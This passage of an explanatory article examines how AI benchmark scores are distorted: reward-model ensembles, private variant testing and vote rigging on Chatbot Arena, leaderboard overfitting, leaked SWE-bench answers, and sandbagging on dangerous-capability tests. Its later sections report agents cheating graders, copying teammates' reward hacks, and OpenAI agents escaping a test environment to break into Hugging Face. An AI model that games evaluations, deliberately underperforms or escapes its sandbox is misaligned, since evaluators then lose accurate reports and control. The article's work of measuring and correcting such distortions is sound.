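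To remedy the empty replies, Cheng and colleagues checked the final answer on some problems. But in another run, with the step scores given double weight, the model began producing long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker still marked correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

### What the minimum costs

The minimum of five scores is noisier than the mean because it depends on just one of them. Suppose five graders have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation. The standard error is then 0.45 times a single grader's for the mean and 0.67 times for the minimum. If one response is truly better than another by a single grader's standard error, choosing by the mean selects the worse one about 6% of the time, and choosing by the minimum does so about 14% of the time.

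Using the lowest score can also be too cautious. With five such graders, the minimum falls below the true value by an average of 1.16 standard deviations of their error. Graders tend to disagree more about unusual responses, so the minimum marks those down more and can rank them below worse ones. Suppose a routine answer is worth 5 and the graders' errors on it have a standard deviation of 0.5, while a more original answer is worth 6 with a standard deviation of 2. Their expected minimums are about 4.4 and 3.7, so the worse answer ranks higher.

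Dai and colleagues object to ensembles and distance penalties because both can lower the scores of good responses that the reward model can judge. Their method penalises only unsupported word choices.

A single faulty grader can also control the result. Reward models learn from comparisons, which determine only the difference between two scores, so each model's scores for a prompt can all be shifted by a different constant. If one grader's scores run from 1 to 3 and the other four graders' scores are all around 10, the minimum always comes from the first grader. The ensemble then works like a single reward model, and training can exploit that model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that pulls all the scores towards zero. This puts the graders on a common scale, but it doesn't fix a grader that has learned the wrong thing.

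Averaging the lowest few scores weakens this veto while keeping some of the protection. The average of the lowest k scores can't exceed the average of any other k scores. So if k graders aren't fooled, the result can't be higher than the average of their scores. A faulty low score counts for only 1/k of the result. The table compares the options for five graders.

| Rule | One score too low: 1, 6, 6, 7, 7 | One score too high: 2, 2, 3, 3, 9 | Graders that training must fool |
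| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Average of lowest two | 3.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Average of lowest three | 4.3 | 2.3 | 3 |
| Median | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 5.4 | 3.8 | 1 |

The last column gives the number of graders that must overrate a response before the result can exceed every accurate score. The other four scores average 6.5 in the first example and 2.5 in the second, and the median is within half a point of both. The median is the better choice when the main worry is one faulty grader. The average of the lowest two is better when training is likely to fool several graders at once, although a single faulty low score still makes up half of the result. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the median with the mean and found little difference. Neither they nor Coste and colleagues tested an average of the lowest few scores.

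## How much private testing raised scores on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models whose names are hidden, and votes for one of them or for a tie. The leaderboard turns these votes into one rating per model. There is no answer key to memorise, but a developer can enter several unreleased versions of a model, see how each is rated, and publish only the best.

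### From votes to a rating

Arena first used a running version of the Elo system. It later switched to the Bradley-Terry model for better statistical estimates, according to *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025). The Bradley-Terry model dates from 1952. It gives each model a rating R and assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

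P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time when paired. A 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of votes, a 50-point lead 57.1%, and a 100-point lead 64%. Arena picks the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. Unlike a plain win rate, these ratings account for the strength of each model's opponents, and they can be used to compare two models that were never paired.

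The method assumes that the votes behind each rating are a fair sample. This holds for any one private variant, since a lucky run of votes is as likely as an unlucky one. It doesn't hold when a developer tests several variants and publishes only the highest rating, because that rating is more likely to have come from a lucky run.

The published confidence interval doesn't account for the selection either. If 27 equally good variants each get a 95% interval, the interval for the top-rated one misses its true rating about half the time.

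### The variants before Llama 4

Singh and colleagues gathered records of about 2 million battles, as Arena calls its comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The released records leave out private models. To find those, the team collected another 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025, asking each model who had made it. (Arena discards votes from battles in which a model gives away its identity, so this didn't disturb the ratings.)

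Besides Meta's 27 private variants, "The Leaderboard Illusion" found 10 from Google and another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. It found none from academic labs. The counts depend on the models' responses about who made them, which can be wrong, and 14 private models never identified a maker. Meta ran its tests just before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and the model it then made public on the leaderboard took second place.

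Nobody has published the ratings of the 27 variants, and the variants may not all have been candidates for the same release, so outsiders can't calculate how much the testing raised Meta's score. Singh and colleagues instead ran two small live experiments with models from the company Cohere. In one, they entered two identical copies of a model without telling Arena. In the other, they entered two different variants of a larger model, both of which had reached the final round of selection for release.

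| Entries | Higher rating | Lower rating | Gap | Models ranked in between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1069 (+19/−23) | 1052 (+21/−22) | 17 | 4 |
| Two variants of Aya-Vision-32B | 1097 (+29/−25) | 1059 (+18/−23) | 38 | 9 |

Arena, which gives the lower copy's rating as 1054, replied that the copies' intervals overlap and that the gap is ordinary noise. That seems right, because the intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each copy, and two identical models would then differ by at least 17 points roughly a quarter of the time. But a lab that always published the higher-rated of two such copies would gain about 6 points on average without improving the model.

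Luck is a less convincing explanation for the 38-point gap, because two equally good models would show a gap that large only about 3% of the time. Each variant also did better on a different set of benchmarks, so some real difference was likely. But one pair can't show how far apart a developer's variants usually are.

### Fifty points or eleven

Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing more variants, but the full version of their paper gives two different estimates. A summary box lists about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text lists about 50 points for 20. The second estimate is better supported because the appendix repeats it and explains how they got it. The first looks like a leftover from an earlier simulation. Arena had objected that the original plot drew ratings from bell curves of an arbitrary width. The revised simulation instead generates battles and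 fits Bradley-Terry ratings to them. The abstract for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, includes neither estimate.

Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It called this gain minimal and said the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. Arena argued that any substantial rise has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

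We can check both sides' claims by calculating the expected maximum of repeated noisy measurements. When models are evenly matched and there are no ties, a rating based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points. The table shows how much this error would inflate the rating of the best of several identical variants, on average.

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
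| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

A gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies a standard error of 4.9, below the 6.3 in the table. Ties could explain the difference, because a tie adds less noise than a win or a loss. If four votes in ten were ties, the standard error at 3,000 votes would fall to 4.9. Recent intervals suggest a slightly larger standard error. For example, Arena lists one model at 1526 ± 10 after 4,273 votes, which implies a standard error of about 6 at 3,000 votes and a best-of-50 gain of about 14. Singh and colleagues calculated a higher gain for the same case, 17.7, because they used the looser √(2 ln n) formula.

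So for identical variants, the two sides are only a few points apart. The number of votes matters more than this difference. With a standard error of 10 points, close to that in the live experiments, the best of 27 identical variants would look about 20 points better than it is.

The 50-point figure is larger because it assumes that the variants really differ. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies ratings with a standard deviation of about 27 points, several times the noise from 3,000 votes. Two variants drawn from such a spread would be about 30 points apart on average, so the 38-point gap between the Aya variants is consistent with that spread. But Singh and colleagues chose the spread, and neither they nor Arena measured it for a real set of private variants, so Arena's complaint that the variance is arbitrary is still partly justified.

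Whether 11 points is minimal depends on what the reader uses the leaderboard for. A model that leads another by 11 points wins 51.6% of the votes between them, a difference that few users would notice. But on Arena's text leaderboard of November 22, 2026, the top ten of 427 models scored between 1,501 and 1,527 (Arena, 2026). Another 11 points would have brought the tenth model level with the third.

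### What fresh votes can and can't remove

If a developer tests 27 identical variants with 3,000 votes each and publishes the highest-rated one, its rating will be about 13 points too high. If the old votes stay in the calculation, 2,000 new votes reduce this bias to about 8 points, and 27,000 reduce it to about 1. Dropping the votes cast before release would remove the bias immediately, but the rating would be noisier for a while. Arena has restricted ratings by date before. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards.

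If the variants' true ratings differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the top-scoring variant of the 27 will look about 42 points better than the average one after 3,000 votes each. Selection bias shrinks when the variants differ in quality, so only 4 of those points are luck, which fresh votes would remove. The other 38 or so are a real difference in how much voters like it.

Arena considers those 38 points a sign that the benchmark is working as intended. Singh and colleagues treat them as part of the distortion, and give the example of a weaker family of models that overtakes a stronger one because its developer could test many variants and the rival could submit only one. If the weaker family averages 1200 and its developer tests ten variants, while the stronger family averages 1220 and has one entry, then with the same spread and number of votes, the weaker family's chosen variant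 has an expected true rating of about 1229. Voters would prefer it to a typical model from the other family. That ranking is useful for choosing a chatbot, provided the developer releases the winning variant, but it doesn't show which lab has the better training method, because one lab had ten tries and the other had one.

The argument over fairness therefore depends partly on who gets those tries. Singh and colleagues believe that only some developers knew they could test several variants at once. Arena answers that any developer may submit as many as it has capacity for, that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, and that in early 2025 it tested nine such models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But it also promised to say explicitly in a future version of the policy that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the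 old wording was unclear. Private testing is common. *Celebrating Community Impact*, published when the site was called LMArena, reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

Arena's defence is harder to sustain for Llama 4. Meta's entry on the leaderboard was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. Arena said in April 2025 that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the released model had no such tuning, "so it's further down" the leaderboard (quoted in Willison, 2025).

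The experimental version's rating was a poor guide to the model Meta released because the two models were different. More votes wouldn't have corrected the rating if voters liked the experimental version's answers. Similarly, a variant that wins among 27 may win because it suits Arena's voters and the prompts they type, and a retest with the same voters will show the same advantage. Finding out whether the variant is better in general requires testing it elsewhere. Running many private variants also gives a developer more of Arena's prompts to train on, which can make its models suit Arena even better.

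Ratings are also an imperfect way to choose between similar variants. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. A developer would therefore learn more about two variants by testing them against each other, but Arena's rules require at least one public model in every battle, so the variants have to be compared through their results against other models. Correcting for the effect barely changes the order of the leaderboard, so the effect matters more to a developer choosing a release than to a reader comparing labs.

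### How few votes change the top

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how many votes would have to be deleted to put a different model in first place. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and refits the ratings to check that the order has changed. It can miss a smaller set that would also change the order, so the true minimum may be lower.

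In one set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two votes was enough to swap two versions of GPT-4 at the top, and deleting three changed which models were in the top five. The table shows the number of deletions that changed first place in several sets of human votes and, for comparison, in professional basketball results.

| Results | Total | Deleted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
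| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

Both influential votes were upsets in which the second-placed version of GPT-4 lost, once to the model ranked 43rd and once to the model ranked 45th. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a loss lowers a model's rating in proportion to its chance of winning, so an upset lowers it nearly twice as much as a loss to an equal. Even so, deleting one such upset raises the rating of a model with 3,000 votes by only about 0.2 points, so two deletions can swap the leaders only if they were already practically tied.

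That makes the result less alarming than the 0.003% sounds. It shows that first place can mean very little, but not that the ratings are wildly wrong, and the basketball figure suggests that close rankings based on head-to-head results are often this fragile. MT-bench is much more robust, but it compares only six models, using 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, so its top models may simply be further apart.

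Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank: the best and worst positions that the models' confidence intervals allow. In the recent listing with the model at 1526, the seventh-placed model had a rank spread of 3 to 14. The spread helps readers spot near-ties, but it comes from the ordinary intervals, so it doesn't account for private selection.

Huang and colleagues' result didn't depend on cheating. A developer can't delete votes, so anyone who wants to manipulate the ranking has to add them. According to Huang and colleagues, the study of vote rigging found that a few hundred fake votes could significantly change the top ranks on a leaderboard with 1.7 million. This is easier than the total suggests, because the effect depends on the number of votes involving the model in question. If a model has won half of 10,000 votes against equal opponents, 300 extra wins raise its rating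 by about 10 points. On the November 2026 leaderboard, that would have lifted the tenth model to fifth.

Arena hides the models' names, so the attacker has to recognise the model from its answers to add those wins. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025), by a different team, showed that attackers can do this accurately. The team worked with Arena's developers on defences such as logins and reCAPTCHA, which it expects to make an attack substantially more expensive. In September 2025 Arena also began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, according to its changelog.

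Private testing is easier than rigging votes, and it breaks no rule. A gain of 11 points on 3,000 votes has the same effect as switching about 47 votes from an opponent to the model. Someone rigging the vote has to get that many votes past the filters, while a developer who privately tests 50 variants gets the same advantage from real users voting honestly.

### The rules in late 2026

In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena promised to mark a model's rating as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel before release. The label would stay until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena adopted the idea on September 18, 2025, under the name "preliminary", according to its changelog. The new tag covers more models, since it applies to any model that a developer tested anonymously and then released, but Arena removes it after "enough fresh votes" without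 saying how many.

Arena's policy still included the tag in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, and in the later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Both versions let developers test multiple variants before release, limited only by "our system's constraints". A variant stays in testing until it has at least 1,000 votes and a stable rating, or until the developer withdraws it. Arena shares the results with the developer privately. Developers can't stop the testing of a public model once it has begun, and Arena will publish the score whatever it is. Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit on private variants and a ban on withdrawing scores after submission, but Arena has adopted neither for unreleased models.

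Arena has done more to address the problem that Llama 4 exposed, which is that the tested model can differ from the released one. A developer that offers a model early on Arena can get a leaderboard score up to two weeks before the official release, but it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model until it can test the public version.

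The preliminary tag doesn't show how many variants the developer tried, so readers can't tell how much to correct the rating. With 3,000 votes per variant, the higher-rated of two identical variants would be overrated by about 4 points on average, and the highest-rated of 50 by about 14.

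## When the individual scores are already corrupted

Private testing on Chatbot Arena inflates a model's rating even though each vote is honest, and new votes can remove the part due to luck. Rerunning the same test won't remove errors in the individual results. Those results can be too high because developers have tuned the model against the same questions for years, because it trained on those questions or similar ones, or because its answers fooled the grader.

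### Learning the answers from the leaderboard

Kaggle hosts machine learning contests in which teams predict hidden labels, such as the quality of a photo. During a contest, a public leaderboard scores every submission on some of the labels, and the final ranking uses the rest. Each public score reveals a little about the labels used to compute it, so a team that submits often can raise its public score without getting better at the task.

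*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. If the labels are yes or no, the attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps the sets that score at least 50%, and answers each item by majority vote of the kept sets. The kept sets agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these slight agreements. The table gives the expected public scores, calculated from the normal curve, for a leaderboard that uses 4,000 labels.

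| Random submissions | Best single guess | Majority vote | Accuracy on new items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81.4% | 50% |

The middle columns show the difference between picking a lucky result and learning from feedback. The bias from picking the best guess grows very slowly, as it does for any score chosen as the best of several. The bias of the majority vote grows roughly as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of labels. Kaggle limited how often teams could submit and rounded scores to five decimal places, but that rounding was far too fine to stop the attack, which works on 4,000 labels even if the scores are accurate only to within 1.6 percentage points.

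Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new best score only if it beats the old one by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the team sees its old score again. With a margin of one point, five submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Actual public accuracy | Published score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.2 | 70 |
| 2 | 70.6 | 70 |
| 3 | 71.4 | 71 |
| 4 | 70.9 | 71 |
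| 5 | 72.3 | 72 |

After the second submission, the team can't tell whether it scored 70.6 or 40, so it has almost no information to use in a majority vote. The published score can rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions the team makes. This limits how many different paths a contest can take, and Blum and Hardt used that limit to prove that the error is at most on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n labels. The formula omits constant factors, so it is a better guide to how the error grows than to its size. With 4,000 labels, going from 1,000 submissions to 100,000 multiplies √(k/n) by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 9%.

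Blum and Hardt also designed a version that calculates the margin from the submissions, because too wide a margin hides real improvements and too narrow a margin reveals too much. It compares each submission, item by item, with the previous best and requires an improvement of one standard error. If the two differ in correctness on 200 of 4,000 items, the margin is about 0.35 percentage points.

They adapted the attack to be more effective against the Ladder, then simulated it on this version. The attacker's score stayed within the range that the luckiest random guess would reach. In the first table, the Ladder moves the attacker from the majority-vote column back to the best-guess column, which still includes ordinary selection bias.

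Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to recalculate the rankings of a real Kaggle contest with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. Only three places changed in the public top ten and two in the final top ten. This suggests the Ladder does little harm, but the contest can't show much benefit because the teams had hardly overfitted.

The guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so ten accounts need roughly ten times the data. This is a problem for a leaderboard that lets companies enter dozens of private variants. The Ladder also needs a referee who withholds the labels from participants. Developers can download many language model benchmarks and score their models in private as often as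 they like, and nobody can impose a margin on those scores.

### Scores fell but rankings held

Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same public test sets for almost a decade without using the Ladder. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked how much this had distorted the scores in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures, by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photos from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid annotators the same instructions.

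Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The table shows some of the ImageNet models.

| Model | Original test | New test | Drop | Original rank | New rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
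| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65 | 65 |

Sampling error can't explain drops this large, because with 10,000 new images it is about one point either way. That leaves overuse of the old test set or a difference in difficulty between the old and new images. Overuse should have hurt the newest models most, since they came after the most tuning. Instead, models with higher original scores lost less. Each extra point on the original test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

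Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models recovered almost exactly their original accuracy. The slope alone doesn't rule out that every model's original score was inflated equally. But Fisher vectors, a method that predates the neural networks in the table, lost about as much accuracy as the newest networks, which makes years of tuning unlikely to be the main cause.

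In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final results in more than a hundred Kaggle contests and also found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Rankings survive partly because models tend to fail on the same items, so harder images lower all their scores by similar amounts. Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse does so little harm because a researcher who asks only whether a new model is clearly better than the previous best is in effect applying the Ladder, which ignores the small fluctuations that an attacker would exploit.

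This favours summaries that compare models over those that state a level. PNASNet would pass an 80% threshold on the old images and fall almost 8 points short on the new ones, although its rank hardly changed. This reassurance is limited, because people made those submissions at human speed and against thousands of test images. When a language model rewrites its own instructions to score better on 16 questions, as in Hu and Tang's experiment, its score can overstate its accuracy by 13 points or more.

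### Training on the test, or on something like it

A developer can raise a model's score a lot without having the exact test questions. When Singh and colleagues added Chatbot Arena data to a model's training, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that uses Arena prompts and an AI judge, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. That is a gain of about 200 rating points on the Bradley-Terry scale, compared with the roughly 11 points that Arena estimates a developer can gain by testing 50 private variants. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the AI judge may favour one side more heavily than human voters would.

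Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the score is meant to measure. If Arena prompts resemble what people ask chatbots, training on them may improve a chatbot. But the score is a poor basis for comparing two developers when only one had the data.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt distinguish what they call "training on the test task" from cheating, because a developer may reasonably prepare a model for multiple-choice exams or school maths without ever seeing the test questions. They gave every model the same extra training on relevant examples before testing it. This largely removed the advantage that newer models had shown over older ones that used as much computing power. Taking the average or minimum of the original scores could not have done that, because those scores don't show how much of this training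 each model had already received.

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems that Bjarnason and colleagues used, had both leaked answers and faulty questions. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after expert engineers filtered an older collection. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and urged other developers to do the same. It explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

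OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the automated tests required specific details, such as a function name that was not in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. Because OpenAI picked problems that a model had failed, the audit was good at finding tests that were too strict but would have missed most tests that were too lenient. The 59.4% figure therefore doesn't apply to the other 362 problems.

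OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem, over up to 15 turns each. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the text for some problems, so it had seen those problems in training.

The strict tests lower scores and the leaked answers raise them, but the two errors don't cancel out. A correct solution may fail a flawed problem, while a model that has memorized the original fix passes by using the function name that the problem leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best published score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

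OpenAI's reviewers confirmed flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems. The next table compares two invented models. Model A is better at programming, but model B has memorized some of the fixes.

| Model | Sound problems solved (of 418) | Flawed problems solved (of 82) | Score on all 500 | Score on sound problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 400 | 0 | 80.0% | 95.7% |
| B | 380 | 31 | 82.2% | 90.9% |

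Model B leads on the full set, but model A leads on the valid problems. The corruption changes their order here, unlike in the ImageNet study, because it affects the two models differently.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. According to Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation five months later, after finding in July 2026 that about 30% of the test's public problems were broken. The top score on the public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passed every sound problem and no broken ones would have scored about 70%, so at least about 10 points of the top score came from broken problems.

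Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI didn't publish the labels for individual problems from either audit, so outsiders can't calculate that second score.

### Agents that fool the grader

An agent can also find a way to pass without doing the task. How often evaluators catch this depends on the model, the test, and how hard they look.

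The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to search records of its cybersecurity tests for actions that broke the rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked attempted to cheat some of the time. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. The rates include failed attempts, and staff read the records by hand to keep cheating out of AISI's published capability scores. Asking the models whether they cheated can't replace checking the records, because they didn't consistently admit to an attempt and described it as wrong less than half the time.

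In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Michael Kouremetis of the security firm Dreadnode measured how much cheating raises scores when passes obtained by cheating are counted. He ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but the models passed only 26.1% of tasks without cheating. Under the strictest instructions not to cheat, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Earlier audits of similar tests had found far less cheating, including one by the US standards agency NIST that found it in 0.3% of logs.

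Results from December 2026 look much better for some of the newest models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). The table also includes rates from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test.

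| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The clearest pattern is a gap between developers, with the seven lowest cheating rates all belonging to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheating may also be falling over time, since both Gemini 4 models cheated much less than the earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash, but these may be different grades of model rather than successive versions of one. Comparing the new rates with AISI's or Kouremetis's wouldn't show whether cheating has fallen either, because cybersecurity tasks offer different opportunities to cheat.

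The average can also hide a problem concentrated in a few scenarios. An average cheating rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that an agent cheats in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the rest. Rare failures can be serious too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

The effect of cheating on the final score varies widely. Anthropic lowered a Claude model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, from 83.97% to 83.73% after correcting for tainted answers, a difference of three questions out of 1,266.

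At the other extreme, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had tested with the same software. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how METR counts the attempts in which it cheated.

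| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. BrowseComp's score is a mean over many questions, so a few bad answers barely change it, but a long time horizon depends mostly on the few longest tasks, and leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of these. None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if the model could have done the task honestly. Leaving the attempt out assumes that the remaining tasks are a fair sample. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

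### What each summary does with a false score

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task, scoring 50 on every honest attempt and 100 on every successful exploit. The table shows each summary's value as exploits become more common.

| Exploited attempts | Best-of-n | Mean | Median | Average of lowest two | Worst-case score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
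| 3 | 100 | 65 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 9 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

One exploit in ten attempts raises the best score by 50 points and the mean by 5. The worst score doesn't change unless all ten attempts are exploits, in which case it is inflated as much as the best score.

The worst of ten scores looks very safe if an agent exploits each attempt independently. If the probability of an exploit is c, the chance that the best score is false is 1 − (1 − c)^10, and the chance that the worst is false is c^10. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8%, the best score would be false about 8% of the time and the worst practically never. At Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of 62.8%, the best would almost always be false, but the worst only about 1% of the time.

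However, independence is a strong assumption. An agent that has found a working exploit for a task will probably find it again on the next attempt, and agents that work together can copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Of the agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too.

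If ten agents each cheat independently 33% of the time, all ten will cheat about once in 65,000 tries. If instead the first agent cheats 33% of the time and each of the other nine copies an accepted cheat 94% of the time, all ten will cheat in about 19% of cases. This estimate is rough because it combines rates from separate experiments, but it shows how much less protection the worst score gives against cheating when attempts share a record.

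Catching the first cheat doesn't always stop other agents from cheating. Vaid found that 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. Keeping the attempts separate would stop agents from copying one another, but they could still find the same flaw in the grader independently.

A strict summary can favour an agent that cheats. Pass^k is the share of tasks that an agent solves in all k attempts, so for tasks marked pass or fail it counts only the agent's worst result on each task. An honest agent that solves a task 90% of the time will solve it five times in a row only 59% of the time, while an agent with a reliable exploit or a memorised fix will pass every time.

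Correcting a false score also affects the summaries unequally. If the evaluator catches the one exploit among the ten attempts and marks it 0, under METR's usual rule, the best score returns to 50 and the mean falls to 45, but the worst score drops from 50 to 0. The worst score, which the exploit couldn't change, is now the furthest from the honest value of 50. Leaving the attempt out instead restores all three summaries to 50, provided enough honest attempts remain.

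## When the system gains by scoring low: tests for dangerous capabilities

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A high score can delay a release or bring restrictions that customers dislike, so the developer may prefer weak tests and the system may sandbag, or deliberately score low. Scores on these tests may therefore be too low, whereas leaked answers and fooled graders make scores too high. A summary of these tests has to be hard to lower artificially, which favours reporting the best result over the worst.

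### Why a low score can pay

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two ways a developer can argue that a model is safe. The developer can show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, which requires only low test scores, or that the model is safe despite having them, which requires safeguards that block misuse and security that stops thieves from copying the model. According to the post, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all moved to the second argument for biology within about three months.

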